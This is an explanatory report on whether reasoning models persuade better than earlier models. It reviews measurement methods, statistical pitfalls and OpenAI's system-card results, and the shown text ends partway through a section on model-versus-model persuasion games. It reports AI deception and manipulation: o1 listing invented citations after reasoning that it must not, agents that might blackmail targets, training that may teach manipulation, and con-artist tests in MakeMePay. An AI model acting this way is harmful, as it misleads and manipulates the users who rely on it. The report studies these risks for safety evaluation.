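# How persuasive are new reasoning models compared with earlier ones, and what risks follow?

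## What are reasoning models, and what does it mean for one to persuade?

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released the first widely used ones in late 2024. As of the end of 2026, the strongest models from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic all work this way. People use these models for advice, customer service and political messages, so it matters whether they are better than earlier models at changing what people believe and do.

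### How a language model becomes a reasoning model

A language model takes in text and produces more text, roughly a word or part of a word at a time. It is built around a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. The strengths of the connections between those units, called "weights", determine what text the model produces. During training, an algorithm rather than a person adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes.

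The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, describes this work in stages. In pre-training, which takes the most computing power, the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. The resulting base model has learned a lot about language and the world, but it does not yet work well as an assistant. Post-training shapes how it behaves. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, or let it produce answers and reward the ones they want. The reward can come from people's ratings or, for mathematics and computer code, from an automatic check on whether the answer is right. People may give high ratings to answers that flatter or mislead them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that training on such ratings may teach a model to manipulate users even though no one intended it.

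For about a decade, most progress in AI came from bigger training runs. Reasoning models added another source of improvement by using more computation when answering. OpenAI (2024) reports in its *o1 System Card* that it trained the o1 series with large-scale reinforcement learning to produce a long "chain of thought" before replying, and that the models learned during this training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes.

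The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then justified the answer line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A reasoning model wrote out several candidates, including a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them, and settled on the coffee bean. The first model defended its wrong answer fluently, so a model evidently doesn't need reasoning training to argue smoothly for something false.

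A reasoning model produces text for itself before replying, which is called its thinking step. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models says this can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The person talking to the model rarely sees the raw text. OpenAI does not return it, and according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's equivalent guide for its Claude models, Anthropic returns a summary at most. In a conversation, then, thinking can normally affect a person only through the reply, by shaping which argument the model picks, what it leaves out, and how it handles an objection.

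Reasoning step by step may not help much with persuasion. Reasoning models have improved most in mathematics, coding and science, where someone can often check the steps. Persuasion has no correct answer to check against, and a chain of thought can also be repetitive or lead nowhere.

An agent is a model that uses tools to take actions, such as sending email or editing code, with little supervision of each step. Extra software around the model, known as scaffolding, lets it pursue a goal, keep a memory, and use a web browser or a whole computer. An agent can look a person up and contact them first, whereas an ordinary chatbot can argue only with people who open a chat with it. An agent can also support its arguments with actions, which might include ordering presents for a target or blackmailing them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

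### Why "newer" and "reasoning" are different comparisons

A model generation is the set of models that a developer releases at about the same time. Compared with the previous generation, a new one may be larger and have newer training data, different post-training and a longer thinking step, all at once. If people who chat with a new model move two points further on a 100-point opinion scale than people who chat with the old one, that would be good evidence that the new model is more persuasive, but almost no evidence about why.

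Post-training can differ even between versions of a single model. OpenAI ran some of its safety tests on a near-final version of o1 and others on the version it released in December 2024. Both versions had the same base model, but further post-training had improved how the released one followed instructions and formatted its answers. OpenAI judged the differences too small to invalidate the earlier tests. That may well be right for most of them, but it is less certain for persuasion tests, which partly measure how well a model follows an instruction to persuade.

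The boundary between reasoning models and other models has also become less clear. In distillation, developers train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some have transferred a strong model's abilities with as few as 1,000 examples. Some of a model's ability may therefore come from another model's chains of thought.

A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and switches the thinking step on and off. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) took this approach in experiments where models tried to persuade other models, using mainly models with such a switch, such as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Many current models still have one, though the most capable generally do not. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* shows that the option varies even within one model family.

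| Developer | Thinking can be off | Thinking cannot be off |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5, Opus 5 (both up to "high" effort), Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 falls between the columns, as it rejects the ordinary off setting but has another that removes the thinking before a reply.

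For the models without a switch, outside researchers can turn the "effort" setting up or down, but this is a poor substitute. Anthropic explains that on Claude models, effort controls how much work goes into the whole response, including the thinking. A low-effort reply might be less persuasive just because it is shorter or contains fewer facts.

A reasoning model with its thinking turned off still has what it learned through reinforcement learning, which may include better habits of argument. Comparing the model with thinking on and off therefore measures the effect of the thinking step, but not the effect of having been trained to reason. Measuring that would require two models that are identical except that only one received the training.

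### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), written mostly at Google DeepMind, uses this broad sense, which includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation works by "exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information" in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Deception is a form of manipulation that plants a false belief. Coercion is not persuasion, because a person can at least in theory resist being persuaded.

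Writers do not agree on what "persuasion" covers. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the research, found that some authors use the word on its own only for rational persuasion. Simon (2026) does the same in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, where he uses it to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject.

One experiment provides a clear example of rational persuasion. A participant believed that burning jet fuel could not have brought down the World Trade Center because it does not burn hot enough to melt steel. GPT-4 replied that steel need not melt to fail, as it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius, a figure the participant could look up. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives an example of manipulation, in which a model is prompted to guilt-trip someone into donating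 to charity. This is manipulation even if the charity is a good one and every statement about it is true. OpenAI reported a clear example of deception, in which a user asked o1 for citations. The model wrote in its chain of thought that it could not supply real references and must not invent any, but then listed references in its reply anyway. OpenAI looked for the first paper on the list and could not find it.

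Philosophers have proposed tests to separate manipulation from honest influence, but these tests have counterexamples. One popular idea is that manipulation is covert. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that this criterion has critics, and treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation that is neither necessary nor sufficient. Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* finds that this test misses some manipulation and wrongly includes some honest influence. Peer pressure and charm can manipulate people without seeming to bypass their reason. People also routinely accept what others tell them without consciously reasoning about it, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation.

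Many definitions of persuasion are also hard to apply to AI, because they depend on what the speaker believes and intends, and it is hard to say what belief or intention means for a language model. El-Sayed and colleagues mention the sender's intent in their general account of rational persuasion, but their definitions for AI outputs depend only on whether the output is likely to convince and by what means. They concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". For example, a fitness coach may cite sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and shame the client about their body in the same session.

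A message that is true but one-sided is the hardest case for all of these definitions. Suppose a town is about to vote on a bypass, and a resident asks a chatbot about it. Someone has set up the chatbot to argue in favour, so it gives accurate figures for shorter journeys and fewer accidents but leaves out that the route crosses a flood plain. This looks like rational persuasion on the definition from El-Sayed and colleagues, because the facts are relevant and correct. They accept that rational persuasion can still do harm when the listener lacks an important fact, as when someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing about the child's allergy. OpenAI, however, counted omitting crucial information as deception if it could leave a user with a false belief, and leaving out the flood plain might well qualify.

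*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Google DeepMind paper, adds the condition that rational persuasion relies on transparent goals. The same paragraph of true statements could therefore count as rational persuasion, manipulation or deception, depending on facts outside the paragraph, especially whether the chatbot disclosed that it was arguing for one side.

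Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments with 10,101 participants in which a model argued for one option, while a control group read similarly one-sided information cards instead. They call their measure of changed beliefs and behaviour "persuasive" efficacy rather than "manipulative" efficacy because honest and manipulative techniques may both have contributed to the change. Most figures on AI persuasion likewise measure how far opinions moved, not whether the means were fair.

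The fairness of an attempt to persuade matters whatever its result. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, which comes from undermining a person's ability to decide for themselves, from outcome harm, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. A failed attempt at manipulation causes only process harm.

### Altman's prediction and three separate claims

People worried about persuasive AI before reasoning models existed. On 25 October 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reproduces the post and explains that the order matters for safety because an AI that cannot yet act in the world on its own could persuade humans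 to act for it.

Altman did not mention reasoning in his prediction or say which humans an AI would have to beat. His concern had shifted by October 2025, when he told the economist Tyler Cowen in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025) that he thought a lot about a model that the whole world talks to and that subtly convinces people of something with no intention behind it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people pretty hard to persuade.

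Discussions of the subject often run together three claims that need different evidence:

1. Newer models persuade better than older ones.
2. The thinking step is the cause of the improvement.
3. The ability is dangerous when people put the models to use.

Any of these could be true without the others. Developers might have made models more persuasive through post-training alone, with the thinking step adding nothing. A model might persuade paid volunteers in an experiment but have little effect on an election because voters never read its messages; Tadepalli thinks this is roughly what has happened so far. The danger could also grow without models becoming more persuasive. An agent that argues no better than last year's chatbot is a greater risk if it can write to thousands of people unprompted and needs only one of them to hand over a password.

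## How is a model's power to change minds measured?

Researchers measure a model's persuasiveness in four main ways. They ask people to rate its arguments, compare the opinions of people who did and did not talk with it, have it try to persuade another model, or record whether people do something, such as sign a petition or give money. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks people understand AI's persuasive abilities much less well than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. This is probably partly because these tests measure different things.

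### Rating the arguments

OpenAI relied heavily on ratings for its early reasoning models. Its main test uses r/ChangeMyView, a forum on the website Reddit where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* sets out the steps. The company collected posts, along with persuasive replies that people had written, and prompted its models to write replies of their own. Human evaluators then read a post with a reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. From 3,000 of these evaluations, OpenAI calculated a percentile score:

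**percentile score = 100 × the probability that a random model argument gets a higher rating than a random human argument**

Ignoring ties, a score of 50 means that the model's replies beat the human replies half the time. The score doesn't reflect the size of each win. If every human reply got a 3 and every model reply got a 4, the model would reach the 100th percentile with replies rated only one point higher. The same model would also score higher against worse human writers.

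The bigger problem is that the score measures how persuasive evaluators find a text, not whether it changes their minds or the mind of the person who posted the opinion. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, warns that people can rate a message as very persuasive and still keep their own stance.

Ratings may still partly predict real persuasion. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* describes critics' objection that a correlation across people does not show which message works better. Smokers who already want to quit might rate every anti-smoking advert highly and also be the most likely to quit, even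 if the top-rated advert changed the fewest minds. But the same paper cites newer evidence that vaping-prevention adverts people had rated as more persuasive did more to reduce their later susceptibility to vaping. Ratings therefore seem a reasonable way to screen messages, but they are weak evidence that one model changes more minds than another, especially if the models' scores are close.

Linch gives an example of a rating that differs widely from a live result. OpenAI's raters put GPT-4o at about the 78th percentile. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o on the forum, it seems to have reached the 98th percentile of real users at changing posters' minds. The Zurich accounts also lied about who they were, including one that posed as a trauma counsellor, so the difference in how persuasion was measured may explain only part of the gap.

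### Randomly assigning people to a conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used what has become the standard design, with 76,977 British participants and 19 models. Each participant rated their agreement with three statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then talked with a model for between two and ten turns, while a control group had no persuasive conversation. Everyone then rated the statements again. The main result is the persuasive effect:

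**persuasive effect = average final opinion in the treated group − average final opinion in the control group**

Suppose both groups start at an average of 48, and the treated group finishes at 58 and the control group at 50. The persuasive effect is then 8 percentage points, not 10, because the control group rose by 2 without the model's arguments. If the model argued against the statement, the sign of the effect is reversed.

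Merely using a chatbot could be one such influence on participants' views, because six of the twelve topics in *DeliberationBench* (2026) concerned how people and AI chatbots interact. The control group therefore chatted with the same kind of model about travel.

Because researchers randomly assign who talks with the persuader, this design is the best available evidence that a model changes what people report believing. But an average does not show how the change is distributed across people. An effect of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points, or that one person in ten moved by 80 and the rest did not move. Participants may also report what they think the researchers want to hear. Follow-up surveys help test for this. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) still detected a small part of the models' effect five to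 ten months later, and they argue that mere politeness would be unlikely to last that long.

Some experiments replace the conversation with a static message, a written argument that the reader cannot reply to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested both formats. GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further in conversation than with a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) further. These figures imply that the static messages moved opinions by about 7 points.

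A conversation lets the model answer objections, but it also gives it more time and words. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so the comparison does not show that answering objections caused the difference. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026) found more mixed results when it compared a chatbot with an essay and a game. The format affected how much more important people said the topic had become to them, but had no significant effect on their intentions or on their belief that the recommended behaviour works. The study asked people how much they thought they had changed, which is less reliable than asking for their opinion before and after.

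The format matters a great deal when comparing model generations. If one team tested an old model with static messages and another tested a new model in conversation, the new one might appear about 3 points more persuasive even if the two were equally persuasive. Other factors also affect how much people change their minds. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), static messages moved people by 9.74 points, more than the average conversation did in the 19-model study.

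### Models that persuade other models

Some tests use a second model as the target instead of recruiting people. In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one model plays a con artist and GPT-4o plays someone who has just received $100. OpenAI runs 1,000 conversations for each model tested as the con artist and records how often it gets a payment and what share of the money it extracts. These two measures can differ a lot. A version of o3-mini without safety mitigations got paid in 79% of conversations but extracted only 9% of the money. In MakeMeSay, a model tries to get another model to say a codeword without the other model realising it is one.

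Such tests are cheap and easy to repeat, and the comparison is fair in one respect because every persuader faces the same target. They also let researchers study fraud without defrauding anyone. However, the results depend on which model is the target. *MillStone* (2025) measured how readily models changed their stance when given arguments, and the most easily swayed model scored 44.8% above the median. Models from the same family also tended to respond to the same arguments, so a persuader might do well against GPT-4o by using arguments that work mainly on OpenAI's models.

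It is also unclear how well a model can substitute for a person as the target of persuasion. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) began with an automated target that responded rationally to information, then replaced it with human participants, partly because people might be swayed by appeals to emotion or authority that would not affect such a target. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) tests the substitution directly by giving models arguments from r/ChangeMyView and comparing their verdicts with whether the original posters said the arguments had changed their minds. Until a simulated target has passed a test like that, its results are better evidence about how models affect each other than about how they affect people. The same applies to the experiments in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, where models tried to persuade other models with their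 thinking switched on or off.

### Recording what people do

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models talk with people about one of eight real British petitions. To be counted as signing, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and press a button. In the two experiments, the models made people 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign than a control group that had chatted about a neutral topic.

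An action is harder to fake than an opinion, and a model's effect on one may not predict its effect on the other. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Both figures are imprecise, since even with 15 data points the true correlation could be as high as about 0.5. A finding about strategies may be stronger evidence: supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

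One possible explanation is that the models changed the minds of people who had not supported the petition and prompted existing supporters to sign it. The effect on attitudes was concentrated in the first group, and the effect on signing in the second.

By contrast, an older paper, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, compared results from 317 studies of persuasive messages and found that the messages' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This body of evidence is much larger, but it concerns variations in messages, not conversations with AI. For now, it is doubtful that an opinion test can show which model would get more people to act.

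Experiments also tend to measure actions that require little time or money. Signing a petition takes a few minutes, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured donations from a £1 bonus. Success at this is weak evidence that a model could persuade someone to hand over their savings or change their vote. The researchers also paid participants, so the tests do not show how many people would have talked with the model without payment.

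### Percentage points can mean different things

Most of these studies report percentage points, but a point does not always measure the same thing. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked Americans for their views on a five-point scale, then coded any degree of support as 1 and opposition or indifference as 0.

| Study | What one percentage point means |
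|---|---|
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, opinions | One step on a 0 to 100 scale, on average |
| Chen and colleagues, opinions | One more person in a hundred in favour |
| Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, petitions | One more person in a hundred who signs |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, donations | One more penny from a £1 bonus, on average |

A shift on a scale does not convert into a change in a yes or no outcome at a fixed rate, because the conversion depends on how many people start near the middle. If 20 out of 100 people move from 45 to 55 on a scale where anything above 50 counts as support, the average rises by only 2 points, but the share in favour rises by 20 percentage points. If all 100 people instead move from 10 to 40, the average rises by 30 points, but the share in favour does not change.

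Chen and colleagues found that their models raised support for giving illegal immigrants in-state college tuition by an average of 20.3 percentage points. In the 19-model study, the most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points on the 0 to 100 scale. These figures do not show that the models in the first study were nearly twice as persuasive, because even a single study can produce very different numbers depending on the measure. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues report that AI moved opinions by about 14 points on average and that 48% of the people who initially opposed the AI's position ended up supporting it. The 48% does not subtract a control group, so it also includes anyone who would have switched without being persuaded.

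### Illustration: how many people does a comparison need?

Suppose that a researcher wants to compare two models using a 0 to 100 scale. People's opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points, which means, roughly, that a typical answer is 25 points from the average. The researcher uses a two-sided 5% test, which accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real. The number of people needed for each model is:

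**n = 2 × σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ²**

Here σ is the standard deviation, δ is the true difference between the models, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for a 5% significance level and 80% power. To detect a 1-point difference, a researcher needs 2 × 625 × 7.84, or about 9,800, people per model. A 3-point difference requires a ninth as many, about 1,090.

Asking people for their opinion beforehand makes this much cheaper. Someone who starts at 80 will probably finish near 80, so most of the spread in final opinions existed before the model wrote anything. A statistical adjustment can remove that part of the spread. If r is the correlation between people's opinions before and after, the adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 − r²:

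| Correlation between opinions before and after | People per model, 1-point difference | People per model, 3-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 9,800 | 1,090 |
| 0.7 | 5,000 | 560 |
| 0.8 | 3,500 | 390 |
| 0.9 | 1,900 | 210 |

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues adjusted for prior opinion, the issue, and the number of conversations a participant had already had. With about 1,000 conversations for each group of human persuaders, their margins of error were about 1.5 points either way. That is small enough to easily detect a 5-point gap between AI and humans, but too large to separate two models 1 point apart.

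Recoding answers as yes or no makes differences between models harder to detect. When opinion is evenly divided, a yes or no outcome has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so detecting a 1-point difference takes about 39,000 people per model before any adjustment. On immigration, the top two models in Chen and colleagues' first experiment were 1.5 points apart, with standard errors of 1.3 to 1.4 points each, so their order may well be due to chance.

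Small studies can miss differences. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that people's beliefs about which country a model came from had no detectable effect. But the smallest effect the study could reliably detect was 0.28 standard deviations, which would be 7 points on the scale in this illustration. Two model generations could easily differ by less than that.

### What breaks comparisons between generations

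The best way to compare an old model with a new one is to randomly assign people to one or the other within the same experiment. Results from separate experiments are much harder to compare, because almost any difference between the experiments can be mistaken for an improvement in persuasiveness.

The choice of issue, for example, can change the measured effect. In Chen and colleagues' study, models had an average effect of 20.3 percentage points on immigration and 13.6 on the minimum wage. That 6.7-point gap is larger than the 3.6-point gap between the best and worst models on immigration.

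The participants' starting opinions matter too, since people who already agree have less room to move. In the 19-model study, the average effect was 9.4 points overall but 15.2 among people who initially disagreed. In Chen and colleagues' August 2025 experiment, the chatbots argued for the same side with everyone, but in a second experiment that November, with mostly newer models, they argued against whatever each participant believed. A simple comparison of the two experiments would therefore probably overstate the newer models' persuasiveness.

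The same prompt can raise one model's score and lower another's. In the 19-model study, models told to persuade with facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than those given a basic prompt. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same instruction, its persuasive effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points.

Claims that AI is now more persuasive than humans depend on which humans the researchers chose for comparison. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) describes one study in which GPT-4 wrote more persuasive messages than political consultants and other experts, and another in which Claude 3 Opus did no better than laypeople. The studies differed in other ways, so they do not show that laypeople are more persuasive than consultants. Chen and colleagues took a human result for the minimum wage from an earlier study because a technical fault had replaced their own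 video with a blank page. That effect was 9.7 percentage points, but it fell to 5.9 after they reweighted it to match their new participants.

Sometimes a developer changes the whole test between models, so the results can't show a trend. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people and found that spoken conversations with the model shifted opinions 65% as much as conversations with a human. For o3-mini, it reported percentile scores from raters instead.

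Refusals can hide a model's ability. OpenAI found that o3-mini extracted less money in MakeMePay after safety mitigations, which may reflect its willingness more than its skill. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem because their chatbots agreed to the persuasion task in every conversation. If a study doesn't report how often the model agreed, a low score could come from a weak persuader or from a strong one that often refused.

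It can even be hard to tell which model a study tested. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol in use at the same time, one with a slider for how much effort it puts into a response. The main text of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' paper reports how persuasive models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were but does not give their thinking settings, so readers cannot tell from it how much thinking the models did before responding.

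Including the same model in two experiments can help separate the effects of a changed test from differences between models. Grok 4 was the only model that Chen and colleagues used both times. If its score rose between August and November, the new design is the most likely reason, and it probably inflated the apparent gains of the other companies' newer models too.

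## Did the first reasoning models persuade better than the models before them?

The first reasoning models probably weren't much more persuasive than earlier models, at least when people judged the writing. OpenAI tested its first reasoning models between September 2024 and February 2025, and people rated their arguments about as highly as those of GPT-4o, an earlier non-reasoning model. The reasoning models mostly beat GPT-4o in games where one model tries to manipulate another, but GPT-4.5, another non-reasoning model, later did better at those games than nearly all the reasoning models.

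### Claude models before reasoning

Models were becoming more persuasive before any of them had a thinking step. In April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, which compared five Claude models from three generations. Anthropic chose 28 topics on which people were unlikely to have fixed views, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. Each topic had one claim in favour and one against, for a total of 56.

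Three people each wrote an argument of about 250 words for each claim, and the most persuasive writer earned a bonus. The models wrote arguments of the same length under four prompts. One asked for a case that would win over a sceptic, one for expert rhetoric, and one for logical reasoning, while the last allowed the model to make up facts and sources. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated their support again. Three participants rated each argument this way, and its persuasiveness score was the average rise in their support. The study had 3,832 participants.

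Newer models scored higher than older ones of the same class. Among the small models, Claude 3 Haiku beat Claude Instant 1.2. Among the large ones, Claude 3 Opus beat Claude 2, which beat Claude 1.3. The human writers scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant.

That last result is weaker than it sounds. The design works out to about 670 ratings for each model and 500 for the human writers, so a difference of one or two points on a 0 to 100 scale could easily go undetected. The writers were also ordinary participants with no particular training in persuasion. The effects were small for the models and the human writers alike, as most readers either kept their rating or raised it by one point.

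Anthropic had no group that rated the same claims twice without reading an argument. As a control, it showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and almost nobody changed their mind. This shows that participants weren't raising their ratings at random, but they may still have misreported their views on the real topics. Few people would deny the freezing point of water to please a researcher, but many might change their rating by a point on the ethics of space exploration. Anthropic accepts that some participants may have felt they were expected to change their ratings. That would inflate every model's score, so it would affect the size of the effects more than the ranking of the models.

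The prompts are a bigger problem for the ranking. Anthropic averaged the results of all four prompts, and the one that allowed invented facts was the most persuasive overall. A model's score therefore depended partly on how readily it invented facts, which may have differed between generations.

The study still matters for judging reasoning models. If each generation was already more persuasive than the last, OpenAI's first reasoning models should have beaten GPT-4o even if reasoning did nothing for persuasion. So a small lead would be weak evidence that reasoning helps.

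### Replies to Reddit posts

OpenAI published its results in system cards, the safety-testing documents it releases with its models. The main test was the one based on r/ChangeMyView. Its percentile score is the chance that a model's reply gets a higher grade than a human's.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Percentile, September 2024 | Percentile, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 50.2 | 38 |
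| GPT-4o | No | 78.1 | 80 to 90 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 69.5 | 77 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 81.8 | 80 to 90 |
| o1 | Yes | Not tested | High 80s |
| o3-mini | Yes | Not tested | 80 to 90 |
| Deep research | Yes | Not tested | 80 to 90 |

The September figures are from OpenAI's first o1 card, and the 80 to 90 bands are from later OpenAI cards. The other three figures in the last column are from *OpenAI: Our models are more persuasive than 82% of Reddit users*, on the news site Ars Technica. Deep research is an OpenAI model built to investigate questions on the web and write long reports.

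In September, GPT-4o scored 28 points higher than GPT-3.5, and o1-preview scored less than 4 points higher than GPT-4o. The other reasoning model, o1-mini, scored almost 9 points lower than GPT-4o. This suggests that reasoning training could not make up for whatever else o1-mini lacked. It isn't evidence that such training makes a model less persuasive, because o1-mini was a smaller, faster model that was particularly good at coding.

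o1-preview's 4-point lead may not be real. If OpenAI split its 3,000 evaluations evenly among the six models in its chart and the human replies, each score would have a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so a 4-point gap could easily be chance.

Post-training also made more difference than the switch to a reasoning model. OpenAI tested two versions of o1-preview, the one it planned to release and a "pre-mitigation" version without the extra safety training. The release version scored 81.8. The pre-mitigation version scored 75.7, which is below GPT-4o, even though it was also a reasoning model. The two versions' post-training differed in other ways too, so the release version may have been more persuasive, despite its extra safety training, because it wrote better.

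Scores also changed between rounds of testing. GPT-3.5 fell from 50 to 38, while o1-mini rose from about 70 to 77. OpenAI warned in December that its scores might differ from September's because it was using a newer GPT-4o and the final version of o1-preview, but neither change should affect GPT-3.5. A switch to better or worse human replies would not explain both changes either, since it would have moved the two models' scores in the same direction. Perhaps the second set of evaluators was better at telling good replies from bad ones. GPT-3.5's 12-point drop, which came without any announced change to the model, is about three times the September gap between GPT-4o and o1-preview.

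In both rounds, the large jump in persuasiveness came between GPT-3.5 and the later models. Reasoning did not cause it, because the jump was already present in GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

### Could the percentile have hidden an improvement?

Once a model's replies beat human replies 85% of the time, its percentile score can rise by at most 15 points. OpenAI said it would count only scores above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman.

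If the grades follow a bell curve with the same spread for people and models, the improvement that takes a model from the 81st to the 89th percentile would take a weaker model from the 50th to the 64th. So there could be a real difference between GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini even though all three are in the 80 to 90 band. If GPT-4o was near the bottom of the band and o1 was in the high 80s, as Ars Technica reported, o1 may have been noticeably better.

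The September scores are exact, and the same calculation, under the same assumption, still makes the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o about six times as large as the step from GPT-4o to o1-preview. Limited room at the top of the scale therefore does not explain why the first reasoning model gained so little.

The human baseline is another weakness. The replies came from unpaid Reddit users, each trying to convince the person who wrote a particular post. The poster awards a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. OpenAI's evaluators were strangers to the discussion, and they may have preferred a neat, complete essay to a single pointed question that would have changed the poster's mind. OpenAI describes the human replies as "persuasive", so it may have left out the worst ones, but it does not say how it chose them. A model that beats these replies would not necessarily beat professional writers.

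Ties may also affect the scores, because the scale has only five grades. OpenAI defines the score as the chance that a model gets a higher grade than a human, and it doesn't say how it counted ties. If it counted them as failures to win, a model that wrote exactly as well as the humans would score less than 50, and would score 40 if grades were spread evenly from 1 to 5. In that case GPT-3.5, at the 38th percentile, would have been roughly as persuasive as the humans, though Ars Technica described it as significantly less persuasive than random humans.

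These problems mainly make it hard to say how the models compared with people. They have little effect on the comparison between GPT-4o and the reasoning models, because every model in a round was compared with the same baseline.

According to OpenAI, some of the outside experts who tested o1-preview for safety found it more convincing than GPT-4o in certain fields because its answers were more detailed. OpenAI noted that this might lead people to rely more on information the model had made up. This is only the impression of a few testers, but they were judging ordinary answers to questions, and nobody had asked the model to be persuasive.

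### Side-by-side political messages

OpenAI's second test compares models with each other instead of with humans, and its scores don't bunch near the top. In each comparison, GPT-4o and another model receive the same prompt and write a short political message for social media, arguing for the same side. A person reads both and picks the more persuasive one. The prompts call for a range of styles, including sarcasm, disparaging an opponent, and logical argument. A win rate of 50% means that the other model is as persuasive as GPT-4o.

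In September, the release version of o1-preview won 53.9% of the time and o1-mini won 46.8%. OpenAI called o1-preview "marginally more persuasive, but not a new tier of capabilities", which seems fair.

By December the result had reversed. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o using more data on user preferences, and the updated model beat o1-mini, o1-preview and the new o1. The score for o1 was 47.1%, which OpenAI measured on a pre-mitigation version because the released version refused to write political persuasion. OpenAI had also switched to the final version of o1-preview, so the GPT-4o update may not fully explain the reversal. Still, three months of ordinary post-training seems to have been enough to cancel the first reasoning model's small lead.

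The ranking of o1 and GPT-4o reversed again in January 2025. In its *o3-mini System Card*, OpenAI (2025) reported that o1 beat GPT-4o with a win rate of 53.3%, while o3-mini, the newest reasoning model, lost to GPT-4o both with and without safety mitigations. OpenAI notes that it used the latest versions of live models such as GPT-4o, so their results might differ slightly from earlier ones. That may explain why o1 did 6 points better than it had the month before, although OpenAI may also have used a different version of o1.

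Across the three cards, reasoning models did slightly better than GPT-4o twice and worse at least five times, and every published win rate was within 4 percentage points of 50%. If reasoning had made models much better at writing short political messages, this test should have shown it.

### Games between models

The reasoning models did clearly better than GPT-4o in OpenAI's two games, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. In MakeMePay, a model tries to get GPT-4o to give up some of its $100. In MakeMeSay, the model tries to get GPT-4o to say a codeword, and loses if it says the word first itself or if GPT-4o can guess the codeword afterwards.

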